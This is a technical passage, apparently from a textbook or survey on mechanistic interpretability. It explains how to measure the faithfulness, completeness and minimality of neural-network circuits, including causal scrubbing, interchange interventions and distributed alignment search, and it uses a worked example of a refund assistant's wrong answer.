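Minimality is much easier to establish than completeness. Minimality requires only one suitable K for each component, whereas completeness requires a small score for every K. A search can therefore disprove completeness but can rarely confirm it.

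In larger models, it may be hard to find any individual component that matters much. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3-4B sorts sentences into two classes with made-up labels after seeing labeled examples in the prompt. A group of "reader" heads retrieves the labels from the examples. Removing twenty of them reduced the model's preference for the right label (measured as a difference in log-probabilities) by 0.74, while removing random heads left it almost unchanged. But removing any single reader reduced the preference by no more than 0.09.

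The twenty readers are not all interchangeable, though these small individual effects might suggest it. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of them and multiplied the output of the other three by four. The amplified heads made up for less than half of the loss, so the other seventeen must carry information that these three lack. Gao and Gao did not run the conditional minimality test, however, so some of the readers may still be dispensable.

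### Objections to the definitions

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván showed that completeness and minimality can both give strange results. In their main example, a node A performs the task perfectly by itself. The model also contains a node that always outputs +1 and another that always outputs −1, and the final output is the sum of all three. The two constants cancel, but zeroing only one of them makes the sum wrong.

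The circuit {A, +1, −1} is faithful, complete and minimal by the definitions above, since removing any one node ruins the output. The circuit {A} also meets all three definitions. The minimality test misses that +1 and −1 are superfluous as a pair because it removes only one node at a time. Merging the two constants into a single node makes the larger circuit non-minimal, even though the model still performs the same computation.

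Completeness has a related problem. It is supposed to detect missing parts, yet the incomplete circuit {A, +1} becomes complete when the +1 is removed. This happens because K can be the empty set, in which case the incompleteness score is the original faithfulness distance. Any unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete, whether it lacks a component or contains a harmful one. The test also never adds a component to the circuit, which would be the obvious way to find out whether one is missing.

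The objection to minimality is serious for anyone who wants the smallest possible explanation. The 1% result for the IOI circuit shows that each node can make a difference, but a group of nodes might still be removable together. Niels and Iván recommend testing every subset of the circuit instead of every node, but that again means testing millions of subsets.

Their objection to completeness mainly changes how to interpret a high score, which is still a reason for concern. The gap of 3.09 still shows that the IOI circuit and the full model respond very differently to the same knockout, but it doesn't establish that missing heads are the reason. Gong and colleagues' version is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares two falls, which cancels any gap that existed before the knockout.

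The constant example also depends on zero ablation, as Niels and Iván acknowledge. Mean ablation would normally replace the +1 with its average, which is also +1, so nothing would change. The problem returns if the two outputs vary between inputs but still roughly cancel. This could happen in real models, which do contain components that oppose each other.

A circuit can also omit steps that none of these tests is designed to detect. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) examined a published circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but no components leading into it, because the discovery method had kept only features with a measurable effect on the final answer. When Mueller searched for whatever affected the sequence feature, he found that detectors for particular numbers fed into detectors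 for lists of numbers, which fed into detectors for increasing sequences. When a model fails, the error may start in omitted steps like these.

### Removing the whole circuit

Testing subsets is expensive, and a poor sample can be misleading, so many researchers now use a simpler test of completeness. They ablate the entire circuit, as in the test for necessity, and calculate the share of the behavior that disappears. This *removal effect* is

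(F(M) − F(M ∖ C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where ∅ is the fully ablated model. The denominator is the same as for the recovered fraction.

In the refund example, the average logit difference falls from 2.0 to 0.8 when the engineer ablates the suspected heads. The removal effect is 40%, a drop of 1.2 out of a total shift of 3.0. The same heads recover 80% of the shift on their own. The average after removal still favors the wrong answer. On a single prompt, a difference of 0.8 makes "60" about 2.2 times as probable as "30". Disabling these heads would weaken the error on many prompts without correcting it.

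Papers often report the result of this test as "completeness", but they disagree about whether a high or low score is better. Arora and colleagues define completeness as the fraction of the behavior that remains after removal, so a perfect circuit scores 0 and the refund heads score 0.6. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the opposite convention and reports a completeness of 0.998 for circuits whose removal left the model with 0.44% accuracy.

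The removal test and the subset test can also disagree about the same circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns "off-by-one" addition, in which every sum is one too high, from examples in its prompt. Ablating heads from the circuit eliminated the behavior entirely and returned the model to ordinary addition. In the subset test, however, the same knockouts affected the circuit and the model somewhat differently, and the researchers called the circuit only "partially complete". The removal test checks whether the behavior can survive without the circuit, but not whether the circuit's parts work together as they do in the model.

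A removal effect can exceed 100%. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that ablating all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. Relative to ablating all the heads, the circuit's removal effect is nearly 130%. Without the circuit, the remaining heads must on balance favor the wrong name.

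### Why the shares need not add up

The refund heads score 80% by one test and 40% by the other, and neither figure is a mistake. The discrepancy comes from how the heads combine with the rest of the model. Consider two paths, A and B, that together produce the whole of a behavior:

| How the paths combine | Lost by removing A | Lost by removing B | Sum | Produced by A alone | Produced by B alone | Sum |
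|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 100% | 100% | 200% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OR (either is enough) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Additive, equal strength | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The percentages behave like shares of a total only in the additive case. A researcher who removes the two OR paths one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

Philosophers call the OR case *overdetermination*. It is a standard problem for the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, because when two causes are each sufficient, the effect still happens if only one is removed. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this idea of causation and will therefore systematically miss such causes.

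The same arithmetic applies to the refund figures. Removing both the suspected heads and everything else lowers the logit difference by 3.0, the full shift. Removing only the suspected heads lowers it by 1.2, or 40% of the shift, and removing only the rest of the model lowers it by 0.6 (from 2.0 to 1.4), or 20%. The remaining 1.2, or 40%, disappears only when both are removed. These are net figures, since some components may be redundant while others need each other.

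The extra 1.2 is an *interaction*. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. With the sign convention used here, redundancy makes the interaction between two paths positive, and an AND relationship makes it negative. The IOI name movers and their backups are a clear case of redundancy. Gong and colleagues found that removing them together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

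The size of the interactions depends partly on the counterfactual input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads in two ways, by the effect of ablating each head in a normal run and by the effect of restoring it in a counterfactual run. Without interactions, the rankings would be identical. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 on a verb-agreement task whose counterfactuals change a single word. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15.

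A close counterfactual therefore makes it safer to treat individual effects as shares, but measuring the joint effect directly is safest. Tests on artificial models may also understate the problem. Researchers often evaluate discovery methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 such models.

### Finding AND, OR and additive connections

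Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between ablating and restoring to work out how connections combine. They call ablation in a normal run *noising* and restoring the original activations in a counterfactual run *denoising*.

Noising finds both connections of an AND gate, while denoising them one at a time finds neither. The results are reversed for an OR gate. Both methods find the connections of an additive gate, which Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate. Comparing the connections each method finds therefore identifies each one as AND, OR or additive.

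Most discovery methods use noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. Chen and colleagues showed this in a toy transformer with two attention heads. When the heads formed an OR gate, a method that removes connections one by one found only one head, and the search order determined which. A method that learns which connections to keep also found only one, and which one depended on the method's random starting point. A third method, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while all the others remain in place, found neither.

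The smallest fully faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and additive connection, but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal eliminates the behavior contains every OR and additive connection, but only one from each AND gate. A search for the smallest circuit that optimizes just one of the two scores will miss parts of the mechanism, even if the score is perfect.

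Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three existing discovery methods and applied them to GPT-2 small on three tasks, including IOI. For the same number of connections, removing the resulting circuits did more damage than removing circuits found by noising alone, though faithfulness was about the same overall. In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For instance, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head.

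The classification is less certain in practice than in principle, because real connections have effects of every size and each search keeps only those above some cutoff. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the same number of connections from each search, which worked reasonably well in their tests but is still an assumption. Many real gates are probably also mixtures, like the partial redundancy in the refund example.

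The refund engineer's natural next step is denoising. The engineer can start from the counterfactual run, where the assistant answers correctly, restore components outside the suspected heads, and look for any that push the answer back toward "60". To check for a dormant backup, the engineer would also have to repeat the ablation of the suspected heads while holding the other components at their normal outputs. If the logit difference then falls well below 0.8, part of the error left after the first ablation came from self-repair that the ablation triggered.

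## Testing a stated algorithm: causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

The refund engineer has several scores for a group of attention heads, but none of them identifies what the heads compute. The engineer suspects that the heads copy the figure from the archived policy, but they could instead be selecting the larger of the two figures in the prompt. As long as the archived figure is always 60, both explanations fit the recovered fraction and the removal effect equally well. An archived deadline of 14 days would distinguish them, because it would cause an error only if the heads copy the archived figure.

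Two kinds of test can check a claim about what a circuit's parts compute. Both swap activations between inputs and use the claimed algorithm to predict the effect of each swap. *Causal scrubbing* makes only swaps that should leave the behavior unchanged. *Interchange interventions* also include swaps that should change the answer in a predictable way.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

If a head carries only the archived figure, its activation on one prompt should be interchangeable with its activation on any other prompt with the same archived figure, however the customer worded the question. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turned this idea into a general test, which makes as many of these replacements as possible at once. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organization.) The test has four steps:

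1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph. Each node is a feature of the input, such as "the archived figure", matched to the part of the model that supposedly computes it.
2. Choose a reference input and start from the model's output. For each part that feeds into the output and belongs to the hypothesis, draw a random input that agrees with the reference input on that part's feature.
3. Compute the part's activation on the new input, applying step 2 again to everything that feeds into it. For parts outside the hypothesis, use activations from an unrelated random input.
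4. Compare the final output with the correct answer for the reference input, and average the loss over many reference inputs.

Suppose a model reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B does the same for the second, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. When the reference input is (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. B's activation can't come from that run, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. A component outside the hypothesis can take its activation from any input. The scrubbed model therefore runs on a mixture of inputs that share only the features in the hypothesis.

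The usual score is the *percentage of loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_random is its loss when each output is scored against the label of another input chosen at random. The formula has the same form as the recovered fraction, and its result can also be negative or exceed 100%.

A high score means little unless the hypothesis is specific. The hypothesis that the whole model matters, with no further detail, scores 100% because it allows no swaps that could lower the score. Each added detail allows more swaps, which usually lowers the score. A detailed hypothesis that scores 75% may therefore explain more than a vague one that scores 95%.

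### Results on two small models

Redwood Research first applied the method to *induction*, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. In the standard account, one attention head records at each position which token came before it. A second head, the induction head, attends to a position where that record matches the current token and copies the token there.

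An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and copies forward the *value* from positions where they match. In the standard account, the value and the query each depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the mark left by the first head.

The researchers tested these claims in a tiny model with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. On text where induction tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the induction heads an unrelated text. The percentages in this study are shares of that 0.053 difference, so the baseline is the model with resampled heads instead of shuffled labels. Scrubbing according to one claim at a time recovered 90% for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query. Scrubbing according to all three at once recovered only 35%.

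The researchers then used the score to find what the account lacked. Including the average effect of every first-layer head, not just one, raised the score to 62%. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, which suggests that the heads match sequences longer than one token. Some first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, and including these raised the score to 86%. Finally, accounting for contexts such as quotation marks, where the first head does not attend to the previous token, raised it to 89%. The standard account describes part of the mechanism correctly, but it omitted information that most of the effect depended on.

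The second study examined a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The proposed algorithm has two tests. One checks that the string begins with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of open and closed ones. The other goes through the string from right to left and checks that every open parenthesis has a partner. The simplest hypothesis specifies only which three attention heads deliver the results of these tests, while the full version also specifies how the heads obtain them.

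| What the researchers ran | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Scrubbed, simplest hypothesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Scrubbed, full hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The scrubbed model recovers 72% of the loss, but its loss of 1.22 is still more than twice that of a constant guess. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance gives a loss of 0.57. By the same formula, that guess would recover 87% of the loss without reading the string. Both percentages are high because the baseline loss is so high. The model is nearly always certain, so shuffling the labels makes it confidently wrong on 39% of the strings, which log loss penalizes heavily.

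One of the researchers later acknowledged that the original write-up should have included this comparison, but defended the hypothesis, arguing that the scrubbed model is overconfident and that adjusting its confidence should make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures support this defense, since the scrubbed model classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. The hypothesis therefore explains some of the model's behavior, though less than a score of 72% suggests.

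### Why later work settled for weaker tests

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing as a standard, partly because its percentages are hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of its developers wrote that it was unclear whether scores such as 20% and 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right. The developer later called causal scrubbing the most reasonable metric available "by a pretty large margin", but doubted that anyone would ever produce a very faithful explanation of a realistic model. The team stopped working on interpretability partly because its scores were low.

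Causal scrubbing visits each part once for every path to the output, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. If no other input in the dataset shares a feature with the reference input, there is nothing to swap. A false hypothesis can also score well if its feature correlates with the real one. In the parentheses study, an early version left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88%. Averaging can hide errors because the scrubbed model may do better than the original on some inputs and worse on others, leaving the average loss unchanged.

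*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard is hard to meet even in favorable conditions. The researchers trained small transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

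Even these circuits were "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, which was true for only some of the tasks. It also requires that parts outside the circuit can take any value they had in training. In early tests, this second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, so Gao and colleagues used mean ablation instead.

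They defend this choice by arguing that an unnatural average value should damage a circuit's performance much more often than improve it, so the test is unlikely to overstate the circuit's performance. They also checked that ablating the circuit severely damaged performance. These arguments reasonably support the claim that the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task, but neither check tests the description of what each part does. They conclude that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

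Gao and colleagues also tested one description by using it to predict a failure. They had found that a model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The intact model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The developer of causal scrubbing had recommended judging explanations by such uses. A successful prediction is good evidence that an explanation is right about something important, but it doesn't measure how much of a behavior the explanation covers.

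### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a *base* input but replaces the activations of a chosen part with those from a run on a *source* input, as in a resample ablation. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm, setting one of its variables to the value it has on the source input, and checks whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

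*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps where they agree:

IIA = (number of pairs (*b*, *s*) with M(*b*; X ← *s*) = A(*b*; X ← *s*)) / (number of pairs tested)

Here M is the model, A the algorithm, *b* the base input and *s* the source input. X ← *s* means that the variable X, or the part of the model matched to it, takes its value from *s*. When an algorithm has several variables, the definition in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair only if the answers agree for every variable.

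In the refund example, the simplest algorithm has one intermediate variable. It reads the archived figure, stores it, and gives it as the answer. Suppose the engineer has found the components that still favored "60" after the first ablation and added them to the circuit, so that swapping the whole group can change the answer. The engineer writes new prompts with archived deadlines of 14, 45, 60 and 90 days, while the current deadline remains 30. In all the base prompts, the assistant wrongly gives the archived figure. Ten swaps have the following results:

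| Archived figure in the source prompt | Swaps | Algorithm's answer | Assistant's answer | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the base prompt | 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 2 |
| A different figure above 30 | 5 | The source's figure | The source's figure | 5 |
| 14 | 3 | 14 | 30 | 0 |

The IIA is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Two of the matches are uninformative because the archived figures are the same, so the algorithm predicts no change. A swap that did nothing would match in those two cases and score 20%. The algorithm's predictions matched in 5 of the other 8 swaps, or 63%. With so few swaps, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 86%.

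The floor is often much higher than 20%. If the answer is yes or no and half the swaps should change it, a swap that has no effect scores 50%. An IIA of 60% is barely better than that, though the same score could be impressive on a task with many possible answers. Any report of IIA therefore needs to include the score of a swap that has no effect.

IIA also depends only on the final answer. A swap that puts "90" barely ahead of "60" scores the same as one that makes "90" almost certain, so IIA can be perfect even when the effect is weak.

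### Distributed alignment search

To run these swaps, a researcher must know which part of the model corresponds to each variable. A model may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so matching each variable to a set of neurons may not work.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "*p* and *q*", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two neurons have the activations

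*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

and it answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. It always gives the right answer. Suppose a researcher matches *p* to *h*₁. The base input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1, and the source input is *p* = 1, *q* = 1. With *p* taken from the source, the algorithm's answer is "true". In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.60 and *h*₂ remains 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the answer is "false".

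The network stores *p* and *q* separately, but not in separate neurons. Its activations are the point (*p*, *q*) rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, every swap gives the right answer.

This network also shows that a high IIA can be misleading. The failed swap is the only mismatch among the 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so matching *p* to *h*₁ has an IIA of 94%. But a swap that did nothing would score 75%, because 12 of the pairs should leave the answer unchanged.

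*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activations at one place in the model, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. It then compares the model's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation, but not the model's weights, to improve the match.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched. They found that the network aligned perfectly, with an IIA of 100%, with an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another also gave 100%, for an algorithm with a single variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the aligned part of the language model represented the two words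 separately and did not represent the relation between them. The perfect IIA had located the information needed to determine the relation, at a point where the model had not yet computed the relation itself.

When every swap matches, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the model, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the model. Exact matches are rare, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an approximate version. The researcher chooses a measure of how closely the model and algorithm agree, a distribution of interventions to test, and a statistic that summarizes the results. The algorithm is an approximate abstraction if the statistic meets a chosen cutoff. IIA is the version where agreement is all or nothing and the statistic is an average. Other versions use the worst case, and the refund algorithm would fail those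 because of its three mismatches.

The theory makes these choices explicit but doesn't supply the cutoff. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) points out that there is also no consensus on which of several definitions of abstraction suits which situation.

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply the method to a model with billions of parameters, the 7-billion-parameter chat model Alpaca. They asked it whether a price lay between two bounds. Of the algorithms they tried, the best supported had two yes-or-no variables, one for each bound, and the alignment persisted when they changed the inputs and instructions. Their version of the method, boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates a variable occupies. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that the search was practical on networks much larger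 than toy ones.

The MIB benchmark also compares methods for this task. Each method must locate one variable of a given algorithm inside a model, and the benchmark scores the location with interchange interventions. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swaps that determine the score, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without reference to the task. The result still favors DAS when a researcher already has an algorithm in mind, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know what the model is computing.

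### A flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm

DAS considers only rotations, but a model might store a variable in a more complicated way. A researcher could therefore allow any reversible mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables, but this would make the test worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a mapping exists between any neural network and any algorithm. They also trained mappings for language models with random weights and reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task.

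A model's activations usually differ from one input to the next, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can use them to identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and produce activations that lead to the desired answer. The score can then be high even if the model does not compute the variable. Testing on new prompts does not fully rule this out, because a mapping that has learned to compute the variable can also do so for new prompts.

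The natural reply is to restrict the mapping to rotations, as DAS does. A rotation can rearrange information but can't carry out a nonlinear computation such as checking whether two names match. But this restriction assumes that models store variables linearly, so the search will miss any variable stored nonlinearly.

The restricted test seems better for investigating a failure. A low IIA could then mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the model stores the algorithm's variables nonlinearly. A high IIA is informative as long as the same procedure scores poorly on a copy of the model with random weights. Any claim that the algorithm caused the failure still depends partly on the choice of mapping.

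### Swaps can work through a dormant pathway

Even a linear alignment can give the right answers for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, and simple arithmetic shows how it happens. Consider a network that outputs its input *x* and has three hidden neurons:

- The first is equal to *x*, but nothing later reads it.
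- The second is always 0, and the output adds twice its value.
- The third is equal to *x*, and the output adds its value.

Without an intervention, only the third neuron contributes to the output. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose the researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal between the first two neurons, which means swapping their sum. The sum is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

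For any pair of inputs, the output is exactly what it would be if the network stored *x* along that diagonal, so the IIA is 100%. But the swap worked by taking information from a neuron that has no effect and writing it into one that is normally inactive. An engineer who relied on this result would attribute a failure to a pathway that did not contribute to it.

The remedy is to split the direction into the part that no later component uses and the part that can affect the output, then swap only the second part. In the example, the second neuron is 0 in both runs, so this swap changes nothing and the apparent effect disappears. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found similar effects in real language models, including on the IOI task.

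Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their alignments. The reply gives reason to doubt that the problem is common and not to reject every alignment with an unread component. But the three-neuron network shows that the problem can still occur, so a researcher who uses DAS to explain a failure should split the direction and repeat the swap.

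### One average hides where the algorithm fails

In the refund example, all three mismatches came from source prompts with an archived deadline of 14 days. The average of 70% does not show this pattern, which points to the other explanation, that the assistant gives the larger of the two figures. If so, a source prompt with deadlines of 14 and 30 days should produce "30", as it did.

That revised algorithm matches all ten swaps, but the engineer chose it after seeing them, so it needs to be tested on new prompts. These could also show where the model compares the two deadlines. Suppose the base prompt has a current deadline of 10 days, and the source prompt has a current deadline of 30 days and an archived one of 14. If the swapped components carry the larger of the source prompt's deadlines, the answer should be 30. If they carry the archived deadline and a later component compares it with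 the current one, the answer should be 14.

Li and colleagues developed a systematic way to find such patterns. They start with inputs the model answers correctly, so a mismatch reflects a flaw in the algorithm and not a mistake by the model. After choosing an alignment, for example with DAS, they link two inputs if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions. They then search for a large group, or *bucket*, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

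They first tried this on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute "(P and Q) or R". One location in the model seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. But in the bucket where swaps worked, "P and Q" was false for most inputs, which makes the answer just R. This showed that the location stored R, not the final answer. Repeating the procedure uncovered the remaining variables and showed that the model did not use the formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)". The two formulas always give the same answer, so testing the model's ordinary behavior could not have shown which one it used.

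The method also works on a pretrained model. Gemma-2-2B read ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but the algorithm worked well for the first three positions and the last one. Among new inputs, those selected by a classifier that used only the position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by one that used the model's internal features had an IIA of 98%.

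A third experiment is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the place where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city, and their alignment had an IIA of only 14.3% on new inputs. Bucketing found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But when both cities in a swap share a language, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that did nothing would score just as well. The buckets are still useful because they show that the alignment fails between languages, but their high scores are not evidence that it works within one.

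If inputs are put in a bucket because swaps between them succeed, the score inside the bucket is guaranteed to be high. The evidence therefore comes from the size of the bucket and whether the classifier can pick out new inputs where the algorithm holds. So far, Li and colleagues have mainly tested single-variable algorithms, and they expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

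For a failure, the first step also needs to change, because keeping only correct answers would discard every prompt in the refund log. The engineer would instead keep the prompts where the assistant makes the error that the algorithm predicts. A bucket would then hold the incidents that one explanation covers, and the incidents outside it would need a different one.

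## How measurement choices change the score

The suspected heads in the refund assistant recover 80% of the shift toward "60" when the engineer overwrites the rest of the model with activations from the counterfactual run. The same heads would probably get a different score if the engineer used average activations instead, or overwrote individual connections rather than whole components. The 87% score for the IOI circuit also depends on such choices. Miller and colleagues recalculated it in several reasonable ways and got scores above and below 87%, some well over 100%.

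### Six choices

Miller and colleagues list six things that a researcher has to decide before measuring faithfulness:

1. Granularity: whether the units are attention heads and MLP blocks, the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, single neurons, or learned features.
2. Component type: whether to ablate nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output.
3. Replacement value: zero, a mean, an activation from another input, or the result of adding random noise to the input.
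4. Token positions: whether to ablate a component throughout the text, or to spare it at the positions where the circuit is supposed to use it.
5. Direction: whether to start from the original input and destroy information, or to start from the counterfactual input and restore it.
6. Set: whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

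The last two choices combine to give four possible experiments. Three are the sufficiency test, the necessity test, and the variant that restores the circuit in a counterfactual run. The fourth restores the complement in a counterfactual run, which should not bring the behavior back. Restoring the circuit is a weaker test of sufficiency than ablating the complement, because the restored information can pass through any later component, including those outside the circuit. If restoring the refund heads brings back "60", components outside the circuit may still have been needed to process the copied number.

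### Re-scoring the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues changed several settings of Wang and colleagues' original test, which used mean ablation over three-name sentences, and compared the scores:

| Setting | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component type | Nodes | Edges | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Mean | Another input's activation | Lower |
| Token positions | Spares those in the circuit | Ablates at all positions | Lower |
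| Sentences behind each mean | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Order of averaging | Average, then divide | Divide, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their proposal. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which is the most awkward of the results. Edge ablation also cuts connections between the circuit's own heads that the proposed circuit omits, and those connections probably reduce the logit difference.

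The lower score from ablating at every position suggests that some heads contribute at positions the circuit leaves out. The effect of the replacement value is less certain. Resampling clearly lowered the score when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes, but the difference for edges could have been due to chance. The score also depended on the prompts, and was higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary", where John is the giver, than for those that begin "When Mary and John".

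Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. One, in a small attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python docstring (the text that documents a function). With edge ablation, it did much better when the replacement values were means than when they came from other inputs. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resample ablation reduces it to 0%, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The researchers who found it wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to capture the full circuit, so this score doesn't refute their work.

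### The ablation is part of the question

Miller and colleagues examine whether one of these scores is the right one, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a row of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the row y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

One attention head in this model uses its connection from the input only to get the position of each letter. Zero ablation erases the positions and ruins the output, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the activation with one from another row of letters, which carries the same position information, so the output doesn't change and the connection doesn't count. The two methods therefore define different correct circuits for the same model and task.

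Arthur Conmy and colleagues used this model in 2023 to test three methods of finding circuits. The methods used resample ablation, but the answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation, and all three methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and used the answer key for resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

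The same distinction applies to larger models. Under zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to include everything that produces the behavior, including whatever makes the model answer with a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part in place, so the circuit only has to include whatever makes the model pick the right name. For the refund failure, if we replace activations with those from the counterfactual run, the circuit only has to include whatever made the assistant say "60" instead of "30". With zero ablation, it would also have to include whatever makes the assistant answer with a number.

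Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which its discoverers describe it, using edge ablation for a circuit of edges and position-specific ablation for a circuit that specifies positions. For other measurement choices, they see no clearly correct method and ask researchers to describe their procedure exactly.

### What later studies found

Later studies have confirmed that these choices matter and shown that they don't always affect the score in the same direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared edges with nodes in five Pythia models that had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. The circuit was a core of connections that the discovery method had selected under every test condition. Preserving only those connections gave an accuracy of 12% to 62%, depending on the model. Preserving every outgoing connection of the same components, as most studies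 do, gave 51% to 99%. The difference reached 85 percentage points in the largest model. Edge ablation lowered the score here, but it had raised the score of the IOI circuit. The extra connections evidently help with copying, while those in the IOI circuit seem to work against the right name.

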